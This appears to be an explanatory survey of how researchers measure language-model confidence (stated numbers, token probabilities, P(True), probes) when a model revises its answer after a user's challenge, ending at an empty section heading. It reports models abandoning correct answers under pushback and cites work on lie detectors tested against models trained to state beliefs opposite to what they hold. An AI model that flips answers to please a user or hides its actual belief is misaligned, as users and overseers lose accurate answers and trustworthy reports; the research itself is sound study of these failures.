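# Stated confidence and internal probabilities when language models revise their answers

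## Stated confidence, token probabilities and probes, before and after a revision

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Chat assistants run on such models. People who use them usually want some idea of how far to trust an answer, and the simplest way to get one is to ask the model. Most models will give a number for their confidence in an answer, and if the user challenges it, they will give a new number for their next answer. This number is the model's stated confidence, which papers call verbalized or verbal confidence.

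When a model responds to a challenge with "I was 90% sure, now I am 60% sure", the statement may reflect a change in some internal estimate, or it may just imitate what people write after an objection. Telling these apart requires another measure of the same change. Researchers can use the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of an answer, the probability it assigns to "true" when asked whether the answer is true, or its activations, the arrays of numbers that pass from layer to layer. They have called nearly all of these "confidence", which explains some of the disagreement between their experiments.

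### How researchers take each reading

Stated confidence is what a model reports when a prompt asks how sure it is. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asked chat models for a best guess and the probability that the guess is correct. In the one-stage version, the model gives both in a single response. In the two-stage version, it answers first and gives the probability in a second round. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, had models rate their confidence from 0 to 10 and divided the score by ten. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each assigned a probability range 0.1 wide. Stated confidence depends on the prompt's wording and scale.

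Token probability needs access to the network's output layer, which computes a raw score, the logit, for each token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(x_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(x_j/T)}$$

Here $x_i$ is the logit of option $i$, the sum runs over the candidate options, and $T$ is a temperature, equal to 1 by default. If A and B are the only options and the logit for B is 1.39 higher than the logit for A, B gets a probability of 0.80. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, read the logits of "a" and "b" right after the words "My answer is:". Because the sum includes only the listed options, B also gets 0.80 when the model puts 0.40 on B, 0.10 on A and the other half on unrelated words.

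Free-text answers run over several tokens, so there the usual measure is sequence likelihood. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, use it to follow a model from one turn of a conversation to the next:

$$c = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p(w_k \mid w_{<k})\right)$$

The $w_k$ are the answer's $n$ tokens, and each token's probability depends on all the text before it. The sequence likelihood is the geometric mean of these probabilities. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a product of 0.36 and a sequence likelihood of 0.71. Without this correction for length, long answers would score very low. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, point out that fifty words at 0.8 each multiply to about 0.000014, whereas the geometric mean stays at 0.8. But the formula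 scores a string rather than the claim it makes, so "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" split the probability between them, even though they are the same answer to a question about the first president.

P(True) gets round some of this. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, sampled an answer from a model, put it back in front of the model as a "proposed answer", and asked whether it was (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability on the first label:

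$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{\exp(x_A)}{\exp(x_A)+\exp(x_B)}$$

P(True) is the probability of a judgement about the answer, so the number of ways to phrase the answer matters less. In their experiments, the values clustered near 0.5 and were poorly calibrated when the prompt had no worked examples, but improved when it had some. They also noted that a language model typically has no explicit way to tell its own tokens from tokens that someone else supplied. P(True) therefore measures how the model rates a proposition in its prompt, which may differ from how sure it was when it wrote the proposition.

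The last reading skips the output altogether. A probe, as *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) describes it, is a model separate from the language model that takes part of the hidden state as its input and decodes something from it. The standard choice is logistic regression:

$$s = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(w\cdot h + b))}$$

where $h$ is a vector of activations and the researcher fits the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ on examples already marked right or wrong. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, averages the last layer's activations over the tokens of the answer, fits the weights on first-turn answers only, and then leaves them alone while the conversation goes on, which makes it a frozen probe. An ancestor of the method is P(IK), for "I know", which Kadavath and colleagues obtained by adding an extra output to the network and training it to predict, from the question alone, whether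 the model would answer correctly. (They fine-tuned the whole network along with it, so it was not a pure readout.) They took the training labels from thirty sampled answers per question. After training on trivia alone, P(IK) separated the trivia questions the model could answer from those it could not quite well, with a score of 0.864 on the AUROC scale explained below, but managed only 0.606 on a word-prediction task. Probes inherit that weakness: they work best on the kind of data their designers fitted them to.

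### Scoring a reading against the truth

All of these numbers claim to be about correctness, so the obvious test is to compare them with it. A reading is calibrated if, of the answers it puts at 80%, about 80% are right. Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

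$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, weighted by the share of answers at each confidence level. It is zero when confidence matches accuracy at every level. For example, a model might give 0.9 confidence to five answers and get four right, then give 0.6 to five others and get two right. The gaps are 0.1 and 0.2, each with weight one half, so ECE is 0.15.

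ECE does not measure how well a model's scores separate correct answers from wrong ones. If the same model gave 0.6 to all ten answers, its ECE would be zero because six of the ten are correct, but the scores would not help anyone decide which answers to trust. AUROC measures this separation. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as one half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The first version of the example has six correct and four wrong answers, which make 24 pairs. The correct answer scores higher in 12 pairs, ties in 10 and scores lower in 2, so AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71. In the constant version, every pair ties and AUROC is 0.5. Conversely, halving all the scores in the first version leaves AUROC at 0.71 but raises ECE to 0.225.

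ECE figures from different papers are hard to compare because the papers calculate ECE differently. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses bins of equal width, and most later work follows its definition. Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of predictions in each bin, and Tian and colleagues square the gaps between confidence and accuracy.

Guo and colleagues found that modern image and text classifiers were badly calibrated, typically because they were overconfident. They also popularised the standard fix, temperature scaling, which corrected most of the miscalibration with a single number. The experimenter divides all logits by the same $T$, chosen on held-out data so that the probabilities fit the observed outcomes as well as possible. A $T$ above 1 pulls the probabilities towards an even split. The most likely option stays the same, so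 accuracy doesn't change. For example, if two options have logits 3.3 apart, the more likely one has a probability of 0.96 before scaling and 0.73 at $T = 3.3$. Kumaran and colleagues arrived at the same temperature for Google's Gemma 3 12B, and got an ECE of 0.09 and an AUROC of 0.88 on questions about the latitude of cities. Kadavath and colleagues needed a $T$ of 2.5 for a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses people prefer. Tian and colleagues perform the same operation by raising each probability to a power, $p_i^{\beta}$ with $\beta = 1/T$, and renormalising. They apply it to stated confidences as well.

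Stated confidence attracted serious attention because of RLHF, which tends to concentrate a model's probabilities on whatever earned reward. Tian and colleagues tested whether stated confidence might have stayed better calibrated than those probabilities, and for the chat models of 2023 it often had. Most of these models did not expose token probabilities, so the comparison estimated answer probabilities from the share of ten sampled answers that agreed. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.068 for GPT-3.5-turbo, against 0.140 for the answer probabilities. For GPT-4 the figures were 0.024 and 0.078.

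That ranking has not held up as a general rule. In a 2026 comparison of thirty open models by Zhang and colleagues, the instruction-tuned versions had a worse ECE for stated confidence than the base versions, 0.287 against 0.191. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time under a minimal prompt, whether they are right or wrong. Stated confidence from such models can show almost no change of any kind.

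### The original answer and the current answer

The research discussed so far concerns a single answer, and research on what happens when a user pushes back developed largely separately. In the FlipFlop experiment (*Are You Sure?*, 2023), Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues gave ten models a classification task and followed the first answer with a challenge such as "Are you sure?". Over 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points. Every model changed wrong answers more often than right ones, which Laban and colleagues took as a sign that the models were less certain of the wrong ones. They may well be right, but they inferred this from the changed answers and did not measure confidence.

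Adding such a reading is harder when the model has revised its answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, require that in any comparison of stated and token confidence, both scores and the correctness label refer to the same answer to the same question. This is easy with one answer, but after a revision there may be two, the original and the current one, and "how confident are you now?" does not specify which is meant.

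A made-up example with two options shows how much the choice matters. A model picks B with token probability 0.80 and states 90% confidence. After the user challenges it, the model picks A with token probability 0.70 and states 75% confidence.

| Reading | Before | After | Change | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, current answer | 0.80 (B) | 0.70 (A) | −0.10 | −0.54 |
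| Stated confidence, current answer | 0.90 (B) | 0.75 (A) | −0.15 | −1.10 |
| Token probability, original answer B | 0.80 | 0.30 | −0.50 | −2.23 |
| Stated confidence, original answer B | 0.90 | 0.25 | −0.65 | −3.30 |

The model's confidence in whichever answer it currently gives fell slightly, even though it went from strongly favouring B to strongly disfavouring it. A paper that reports "confidence fell by 0.10" without naming the answer leaves readers unable to tell which of these changes it measured.

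The last column uses log odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which for two options equal the difference between the logits divided by $T$. Log odds suit revisions because, under Bayes' rule, evidence shifts them by an amount that depends on its strength and not on the starting point. By the token probabilities, B went from 4 to 1 in favour to 7 to 3 against, so the challenge acted like evidence 9.3 times more likely if A is right than if B is right. By stated confidence, the factor is 27, almost three times as large, although the two drops in probability were fairly close, at 0.50 and 0.65.

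The 25% for B in the bottom row rests on the assumption that a model which states 75% for A would have stated 25% for B if asked. With two options those numbers are at least coherent, though a model's stated numbers don't have to add up to 100. With four options the missing 25% could be split in any way among the other three, so the experimenter has to ask about B by name. One way to do this is with a prompt like the one in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, which includes the model's previous answer and a request for the likelihood that this answer is correct.

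Token probabilities are easier to measure in multiple choice, because the logit for the abandoned option is still available after a revision. Kumaran and colleagues use this to track confidence in the option the model first chose, whether or not the model still chooses it at the end, because that is the quantity a Bayesian would update on hearing advice. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, measure confidence in the correct answer at each turn, as well as confidence in the model's current guess.

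In free text, the researcher has to feed the old answer back in after the new context and score its tokens there. This probably biases the comparison against the old answer. Kim and Kang compared answers that the same model gave to the same question under two different prompts. Under the prompt that had produced one of the answers, that answer scored 0.187 higher on average than the other, but in a neutral context the two scored almost the same. They did not test conversations, but the same effect should occur there, since a model generates its current answer because that answer is likely given the latest text.

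When a model writes "I was 90% sure, now I am 60% sure" after a challenge, the 90% is a second-turn statement about the first turn. The model can copy the earlier figure if it is still in the conversation, but if no one asked for its confidence at the time, there may be no figure to copy. It is safer to record confidence before the challenge and hide it from the model. This is possible with a language model but not realistically with a human subject, and Kumaran and colleagues take advantage of it. They read the first-turn probabilities from the logits, and in half of their conditions they also replace the model's earlier answer with "xx" before the second turn.

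### Level, direction and size

Even when both readings refer to the same answer, they can differ in level, or in the direction or size of their change.

The two numbers differ in level when they are unequal at a given moment. In the example, the stated confidence for B starts 0.10 above the token probability and ends 0.05 below it. A difference in level alone does not show that a reported shift is false, because a model whose stated confidence is always 0.15 above its token probability would still report every change correctly.

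It is more serious when the two measures move in opposite directions. Suppose the model keeps B after the challenge, its token probability for B rises from 0.80 to 0.88, and its stated confidence drops from 90% to 70%. The model is then reporting growing doubt that its token probability doesn't reflect. Tran observed this in practice, with stated confidence falling on the same turns on which sequence likelihood rose.

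Two measures can change in the same direction but by different amounts, as in the table, where the drops for B are 0.65 and 0.50. This is the hardest of the three kinds of disagreement to establish, because it depends on the scale. If the 0.80 and 0.30 were raw probabilities from a model that needs a temperature of 3.3, the scaled values would be 0.60 and 0.44, and the drop would shrink from 0.50 to 0.17. No temperature can reverse the direction of a change between two options, but any claim that a model "overstates" its change of mind depends on the choice of $T$. Changes in stated confidence are also hard to measure at the ends of the scale, where 100% corresponds to infinite log odds.

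Most existing evidence on whether stated confidence and token probabilities agree compares different questions at one moment, not the same question at two moments. Zhang and colleagues, in their study of thirty models, separate association (whether the scores rise and fall together across questions), magnitude agreement (whether they are close in value) and calibration. Magnitude agreement corresponds to level. Association differs from direction because it does not follow any single question through a change. The association they found was weak. Averages over whole tasks correlated at 0.48, but the mean correlation across questions within a setting was only 0.135. This is partly because instruction-tuned models often have token probabilities near 1 and stated scores near the top of the scale, which leaves little variation to correlate. A low correlation is a reason to doubt reported shifts,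 but it does not settle whether they are wrong, since a model could rank questions poorly and still lower both numbers whenever someone gives it good reason to.

Calibration is separate again. Two readings can agree perfectly with each other and both be wrong about the world.

### Why an internal reading is not automatically a belief

The experiments do not justify treating the token probability or the probe as what the model "really" thinks and judging the stated number against it. Keeling and Street, philosophers at Google Research, ask whether language models have credences, meaning literal degrees of belief. They find it plausible that such states exist but consider the current evidence inconclusive. More seriously, they argue that even if models do have credences, the usual techniques for measuring them (asking for a report, counting agreement across samples, reading output probabilities)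 may fail to track them.

A token probability estimates how likely a token is to come next. It depends on what the model has learned about the world, but also on the format of the prompt, habits of phrasing and whatever training has taught the model about agreeing with people. These other influences can be large. When Kim and Kang held the answers fixed and changed only the text in front of them, the mean token score went from 0.149 to 0.732. A user's challenge also adds new text in front of the answer. Some of any shift in token probability after a revision may therefore come from the changed context rather than from a new estimate of what is true, and a before-and-after comparison alone cannot separate the two.

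*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* warns that a probe trained to separate right answers from wrong ones may detect some property of the activations other than truth. Kadavath and colleagues raised a similar concern about P(IK), which might have learned how hard a question is in general rather than whether the model knows the answer. They compared two models of similar ability trained on different data, and each predicted its own knowledge somewhat better than the other's. P(IK) therefore captured something specific to each model's own knowledge, but the effect was not large.

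Researchers who need to define belief for other purposes tend to do so through behaviour. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, acknowledges that attributing beliefs to language models is disputed and looks for answers that stay consistent across related questions. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a "default belief" as the answer the ordinary assistant persona gives consistently across five samples when it has no incentive to lie. These definitions are sensible for detecting lies but less useful for studying revisions, because fresh samples taken outside the conversation return the model's starting position, however much its position has changed during the conversation.

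The most direct check would use models whose beliefs are known in advance. Cooney and Africa (2026), in *Did you lie?*, came close to this by testing lie detectors on thirteen models trained to hold a hidden belief opposite to what they say, with the belief confirmed in the models' written reasoning. Every detector that relied on token probabilities or activations did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. Only a judge that read the reasoning text still performed well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the confirmation procedure gave it an advantage by favouring beliefs that appear in such text. Cooney and Africa conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. Their detectors were meant to identify lies, not measure certainty, but they used the same token probabilities and activations as studies of revision.

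## How the way of asking changes the stated confidence

To compare a model's stated confidence before and after a revision, a researcher has to ask for it at least twice. If the two questions differ in wording, scale or surrounding text, the stated confidence can change even though nothing relevant to the answer has changed.

### The same answers after different prompts

Kim and Kang measured how much the preceding text changes the sequence likelihood of a model's guess. They asked each of five open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, questions from four datasets. One prompt asked for a short guess and the probability that the guess was correct. Kim and Kang kept the guess, the stated probability and the right-or-wrong label from that reply fixed, then fed the guess back in after several different texts and computed its sequence likelihood each time.

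The stated confidence never changed in this design, so its AUROC stayed at 0.702, averaged over the twenty combinations. The AUROC of the token score depended on what came before the answer:

| Text in front of the answer | Token AUROC | Score that ranks answers better |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question, with "Answer:" ending the user's message | 0.568 | Stated |
| Bare question, with "Answer:" opening the model's reply | 0.549 | Stated |
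| Question with an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.722 | Token |
| The original prompt, which also asks for a probability | 0.757 | Token |

A reader would conclude from the first row that stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than token probability does, but would conclude the opposite from the last row, which uses the same answers. Between those two rows, the score with the higher AUROC switched in 8 of the 20 combinations, by margins too large to be sampling noise. The score with the lower expected calibration error also switched in 8. A change of scale cannot explain the AUROC result, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Most of the change came from the instruction to give a short guess. The request for a probability hardly affected the ranking, but it raised the mean token score from 0.66 to 0.73.

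A study of revisions has the same problem if it measures the initial answer's token probability after a bare question and the revised answer's at the end of a conversation full of instructions, because the added text alone can raise the score. Recalibrating once, at the start, doesn't fix this. Kim and Kang fitted a calibration curve in the bare context and applied it to the same answers in the original prompt, and also did the reverse. In all twenty combinations, the resulting probabilities were less accurate than those from a curve fitted in the context where it was applied. A temperature chosen on first-turn answers therefore needs to be checked again on second-turn answers.

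In a separate test, Kim and Kang wrote an answer into the model's reply and let the model add only its confidence, as a probability. On trivia questions, models stated 0.114 more confidence in the reference spelling of a correct answer than in another accepted form of it. Across all four datasets, they stated only 0.056 more confidence in a correct answer than in a plausible wrong one. So the choice between two correct wordings could affect stated confidence more than whether the answer is right. Models also stated 0.044 more confidence in their own wrong answers than in wrong answers from other models.

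When a researcher asks about both the original and the current answer, part of the difference in confidence will come from the wording if one answer is in the model's own words and the other comes from an answer key. Copying both answers verbatim from the model's replies avoids this. Supplying them in a fresh copy of the conversation also seems fairly safe, since 97% of the stated values stayed the same when Kim and Kang gave a model its own answer back.

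### Scales, rounding and wording

Most experiments ask for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that models use only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values. For each of the six models they tested, the three most common values made up 78% to 92% of replies. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 most often gave 95. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68% of questions, although only 79% of those answers were right.

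Rounding can exaggerate a change in stated confidence or hide it. Suppose a model rounds a finer estimate to the nearest five. A fall from 93 to 92 then appears as a fall from 95 to 90, while a fall from 97 to 93 doesn't appear at all. Averaging over many questions reduces this distortion, but a claim about a single conversation should not rest on a five-point change.

Ratings at the top of the scale cause a different error. A model that states 100 before and after a challenge may seem unmoved only because the scale goes no higher. Random variation can also make confidence appear to fall in response to the challenge, since a rating that starts at 100 can only go down. If confidence falls as much in a re-ask control, where the model is just asked to answer again, the challenge did not cause the fall. No method fully corrects for the scale's upper limit, but reporting how many ratings are at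 the top, and analysing the others separately, shows how much of the data could have risen.

Dai and Wang recommend asking models to rate their confidence from 0 to 20. They scored each scale by how well high and low ratings separated a model's right answers from its wrong ones, relative to a baseline for the same model, where 1 is ideal. The 0 to 20 scale scored higher than the 0 to 100 scale for every model, though only slightly for GPT-5.2 (0.95 against 0.92). The benefit stayed the same when they sampled replies more randomly. But their score divides ratings into high and low at a cut-off of 0.9 or 0.95, and the scales have different numbers of values above it, so the cut-off may account for part of the difference.

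Models adapt badly to unusual scales. When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the replies stayed bunched near 100. On a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of one model's replies fell clearly outside the permitted range. This makes it risky to change scales between turns. To compare scales, a researcher converts a reply $c$ on a scale from $l$ to $u$ into

$$\hat c = \frac{c-l}{u-l}$$

A reply of 95 becomes 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 100, but 0.875 on a scale from 60 to 100. A model that habitually answers 95 would therefore appear 7.5 percentage points less confident on the second scale.

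In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) separately reworded the prompt that asked for the answer and the prompt that asked for confidence, using models from 7 to 123 billion parameters. The seven confidence prompts used different numerical ranges, swapped "probability" for "confidence" or "certainty", or offered verbal options such as "Likely". Rewording the answer prompt gave an average standard deviation of 0.014 in the stated confidence, while rewording the confidence prompt gave 0.087, about six times as much. The verbal options caused more problems than changes of range or keyword, especially in models of 32 billion parameters or fewer.

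Some individual cases vary far more than those averages. A 123-billion-parameter Mistral model answered "titanium" to a trivia question under ten wordings of the answer prompt. It stated a confidence of 1.00 after five of them and 0.00 after the other five. If a revision experiment had used a wording from the first group before the revision and one from the second group after it, the model's confidence would have appeared to drop from 1.00 to 0.00.

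Stated confidence can also mislead when it stays steady. Xia and colleagues measured how much confidence changed when the meaning of the answer changed, beyond how much it varied between rewordings of the same answer. Stated confidence changed by an average of only 0.03 to 0.08, depending on the dataset, while P(True) changed by 0.18 to 0.28. If a model replaces one answer with another and states 95% for both, it may be equally sure of each, or it may be a model that would state 95% for almost any answer. A simple check is to ask it to rate an answer it should reject. In Kim and Kang's experiment, models gave answers taken from unrelated questions an average rating of 0.183, so they could at least tell a clearly wrong answer from a plausible one.

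Stated confidence is more inflated on hard questions. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions with ten options each. The models got between 16% and 29% right. Their mean stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their token probability. On easier datasets, stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than token probability and sometimes worse. A gap measured on easy questions is therefore a poor guide to the gap on hard ones, and an experiment that challenges models mostly on hard questions will start with many confidence ratings near the top of the scale.

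Karmakar and Chatterjee first asked models for their confidence as a decimal between 0 and 1, then repeated the test asking for a percentage. Stated confidence stayed above both accuracy and token probability for all five models. Its excess over accuracy changed by less than 10 points for four of them, but fell from 60 points to 32 for Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. The Llama comparison is shaky because only one of the three answer prompts still produced enough readable replies when the question asked for a percentage. I would expect reported shifts in confidence also to keep their direction but not always their size when the phrasing changes, which is a good reason to test any such shift with two phrasings.

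### Replies without a readable number

To measure stated confidence, a program must also be able to find a number in the model's reply. Karmakar and Chatterjee kept the confidence question fixed and varied only the earlier prompt that asked for the answer. When the task was to judge whether a film review is positive, their program found a number in 98.8% of Mistral-7B's replies after one answer prompt and in 0.2% after another. Asking for a percentage raised the lower figure to 32.4%. Part of the cause may be that replies to the confidence question were limited to eight tokens, so a reply that opened with a full sentence would have ended before the number. Averaging over all the prompts would have hidden the failure, so they report the share of readable replies for each combination of model, dataset and prompt, and leave combinations below 80% out of their averages for stated confidence.

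Researchers often drop replies with no readable number. In a study of revisions, this can remove the very cases in which confidence fell most. Take 100 made-up conversations in which the model first states 90%. After a challenge, it states 85% in 60 of them and in the other 40 replies with something like "I can't be certain", giving no number. Dropping the 40 gives a fall of 5 points. If those replies stood for a confidence of 50%, the real average would be 71% and the fall 19 points. Without any assumption about them, the average could lie anywhere from 51% to 91%, so we can't tell whether confidence fell. Reporting these limits and the parse rate at each turn shows readers how much the missing numbers could change the result.

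The way unreadable replies are scored can reverse a comparison between prompts. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, tested seven models on multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages, using one prompt to ask for an answer and a stated confidence and another to obtain token probabilities. On questions where both replies were readable, the prompt that asked for confidence gave slightly more accurate answers than the other. When Grimbly counted unreadable replies as wrong, it gave less accurate answers.

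When a model revises its answer, its reply may contain two confidence figures, as in "I was 0.9 sure, now I am 0.6 sure." A program that records only the first will miss the change. Programs can also misread the answer itself. Karmakar and Chatterjee scored replies by looking for the answer letter at the start of the reply or of its last line. They found that this rule put average accuracy at 14% when models reasoned before answering, while a rule that searched the same replies for a final answer put it at 76%. The same error could easily occur when a model responds to a challenge with an explanation, and the researcher would then wrongly conclude that the challenge had sharply reduced the model's accuracy. Keeping the full text of every reply lets researchers find and correct such errors later.

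### Which answer the number describes

Grimbly's two prompts produced the same answer on only 73% of the African-language questions in AfriMMLU, a translated set of school and university questions. On the rest, the stated confidence was for one answer and the token probability was for another, so subtracting one from the other would have made a difference in answers look like a difference in certainty.

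Grimbly avoided this by scoring each kind of confidence against the answer from its own prompt. In the African languages, ECE was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability, while in English both were 0.231. The extra error in the African languages remained on questions where both prompts produced the same answer, so different answers cannot fully explain it. Grimbly suggests fixing the answer before asking for confidence, which would separate the effect of stating confidence from the effect of the answer choice.

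When a study challenges a model's answer and lets the model revise it, it is cleaner to get the answer first in both turns and then ask for a confidence rating of that exact answer. If the first turn asks for the answer and confidence together and the second asks for them separately, the change in format could alter the answer, the rating or both, and the researcher would wrongly attribute the effect to the challenge. Asking for both together may also change the activations that a probe reads.

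The rest of the template should stay the same too. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that moving the instruction away from the text it referred to cut Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on a news-classification task from 75% to 28%. A second turn that restates the question in a new layout could therefore change many answers even if the user didn't object. Asking again in that layout without the objection shows how many answers change because of the layout.

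A researcher who asks a model to rate its confidence only in its revised answer could miss a sharp drop in its confidence in the original answer, so both need a rating.

### An earlier rating in the conversation

If an earlier rating of 90% stays in the conversation, it can move the next rating closer to 90%. The researcher would then conclude that confidence is stable, although the model may largely have copied the number. The researcher could also wrongly conclude that confidence fell. A challenge that follows a stated 90% may read as a complaint about that figure, and the model may lower it because people usually do so in such exchanges.

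None of the experiments above separates the effect of a visible rating from the effect of the rest of the conversation. But researchers can easily leave the rating out of the conversation that contains the challenge, so they don't need to wait for an estimate of its effect. Most model interfaces receive the whole conversation with every request, so a researcher can continue the same conversation in separate branches. One branch asks for the initial rating and ends there. Another goes straight from the original answer to the challenge, without the rating in the model's input.

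The original and current answers need to be rated in separate branches for the same reason. If a model has just given option A 75%, and B is the only alternative, it can get 25% for B by subtraction. If it were asked about B in a separate branch, it might give 60%, revealing an inconsistency that subtraction would have hidden.

### Confidence that drifts without a challenge

A longer conversation may change a model's next confidence rating even when the earlier rating is hidden. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Harshavardhan (2026) looked for such drift using follow-up prompts that raised no objection to the answer. In the long conversations, each model answered a question and then received four more prompts, such as a request to elaborate or to explain its reasoning, with the full history visible. For comparison, Harshavardhan asked the same questions five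 times in fresh conversations. Each model received 15 questions in the long conversations, of which five were factual, five technical and five open-ended.

The predicted rise in confidence did not appear. From the first turn to the fifth, the mean stated confidence of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell by 0.032, compared with 0.004 over the fresh repetitions. GPT-5.2 rose by 0.007 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.001, but neither change was statistically significant. Nearly all of the change came from the open-ended questions, where Claude fell by 0.094 and GPT-5.2 rose by 0.026. On factual questions, the average change was zero for all three models. But their confidence on those questions was already close to 100%, so it had little room to rise, and rounding could have hidden small falls.

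These figures are weak evidence. Claude's result rests almost entirely on five questions. It is also unclear how the drift score was calculated, because it requires a rating at both the first and fifth turns, but the prompt about confidence appears only once in each conversation, at a random position. The test statistic for Gemini differs between the abstract and the results table, although neither value is significant. Some of the follow-ups are also not neutral. Asking what the model is least confident about prompts it to look for weaknesses, and asking it to elaborate adds new reasoning to the conversation.

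Harshavardhan's larger claim, that long conversations stop calibration from improving naturally, looks like an artefact. It relies on Gemini's ECE falling from 0.327 to 0.005 between the first and second fresh repetitions. But a model carries nothing from one fresh conversation to the next, so the order of the repetitions should make no difference. The drop more likely comes from how the open-ended questions were scored. These questions make up a third of the sample and have no single correct answer. If they were all marked wrong while the model stated nearly 100% confidence, they alone would produce an ECE of about one third.

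Still, the possibility of drift is enough to require a control, and stated confidence also falls with turn depth in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Without one, a researcher who challenges a model at the fifth turn may credit the challenge with a fall that five turns of any conversation would have caused. The control is a branch with the same number of turns, in which a re-ask replaces the challenge. If $c_0$ is the initial confidence in an answer, the effect of the challenge beyond that of being asked again is

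$$(c_{\text{challenge}}-c_0)-(c_{\text{re-ask}}-c_0)=c_{\text{challenge}}-c_{\text{re-ask}}$$

Suppose confidence in the original answer starts at 90%, falls to 84% after a re-ask and to 70% after a challenge. Subtracting the 6-point drop after the re-ask from the 20-point drop after the challenge leaves 14 points attributable to the challenge. A re-ask may suggest that something was wrong with the answer, so this subtraction removes the effect of being asked again as well as that of length. The initial rating cancels out of the formula, but the researcher still needs it to see whether confidence started at the maximum.

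### A procedure for a sound comparison

1. Before collecting data, fix the model version, the sampling settings, the layout of the question, the confidence scale and the rules for extracting answers and numbers. Write one confidence question that quotes the answer it asks about, so that the same wording works at every turn.

2. Ask for the answer without mentioning confidence. Save the conversation at this point, because every later branch starts from a copy of it.

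3. In one branch, ask how likely the quoted answer is to be correct, and then end the branch. Read the token probability of the same answer from a saved copy that contains no rating, and record the exact text in front of it.

4. In a second branch, send the challenge and request an answer. In a third, send a re-ask with the same layout and the same number of turns. Neither branch should contain the initial rating.

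5. Copy the conversation again after each new answer. Ask for confidence in the original answer in one copy and in the current answer in another, quoting the model's own words both times. Read the token probabilities of both answers with the same final instruction in front of them as in step 3. If the model has kept its answer, one rating is enough.

6. For each answer, compare the ratings after the challenge with those after the re-ask. Do the same for the token probabilities, checking their calibration separately at each turn. Keep conversations in which the answer changed apart from those in which it stayed the same.

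7. Report the parse rate for every turn and branch, the share of ratings at the top of the scale, and the range of results that the missing replies would allow.

8. Repeat the ratings with a second phrasing on a different scale, using fresh branches. With one phrasing, the procedure takes at most three requests for answers and five for ratings per question, and the second phrasing adds five more. If the direction of the shift survives but its size changes, report only the direction as a finding about the model.

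## Token probabilities when a model receives advice that contradicts its answer

Token probabilities can change by the wrong amount when a model reconsiders an answer, although researchers often use that change to check the change of mind a model reports. Kumaran and colleagues measured this error by giving a model advice for which they could calculate the correct change. The model answered a two-option question, received a second model's supposed answer and that model's accuracy, and then answered again.

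### The experiment

In the main runs, Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities. One question asked whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak was 16.8 or 25.3. The wrong option was always about 50% above or below the right one, and with that gap the model got about three quarters of the questions right.

The second prompt described an adviser, another language model trained on the same dataset. The adviser was fictional, so Kumaran and colleagues could choose its answer and stated accuracy freely. It agreed with the model's first answer, contradicted it, or gave neutral advice, in which "xx" replaced the adviser's answer. Its stated accuracy ranged from 50%, no better than guessing, to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The prompt showed the model its own first answer in half of the conditions and replaced that answer with "xx" in the other half. These combinations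 made 36 conditions, and the model answered every question once in each.

The baseline is the condition with a hidden answer and neutral advice, because it gives the model no new information. Any change in this condition must come from random sampling or small differences between the prompts.

Confidence in this study is the calibrated token probability of the original answer, whether or not the model kept it. Kumaran and colleagues reused the first-turn temperature of 3.3 on the second turn without refitting it. The baseline result is reassuring about this choice, because average confidence in the original answer ended within 0.001 of its starting value.

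### The effect of seeing its own answer

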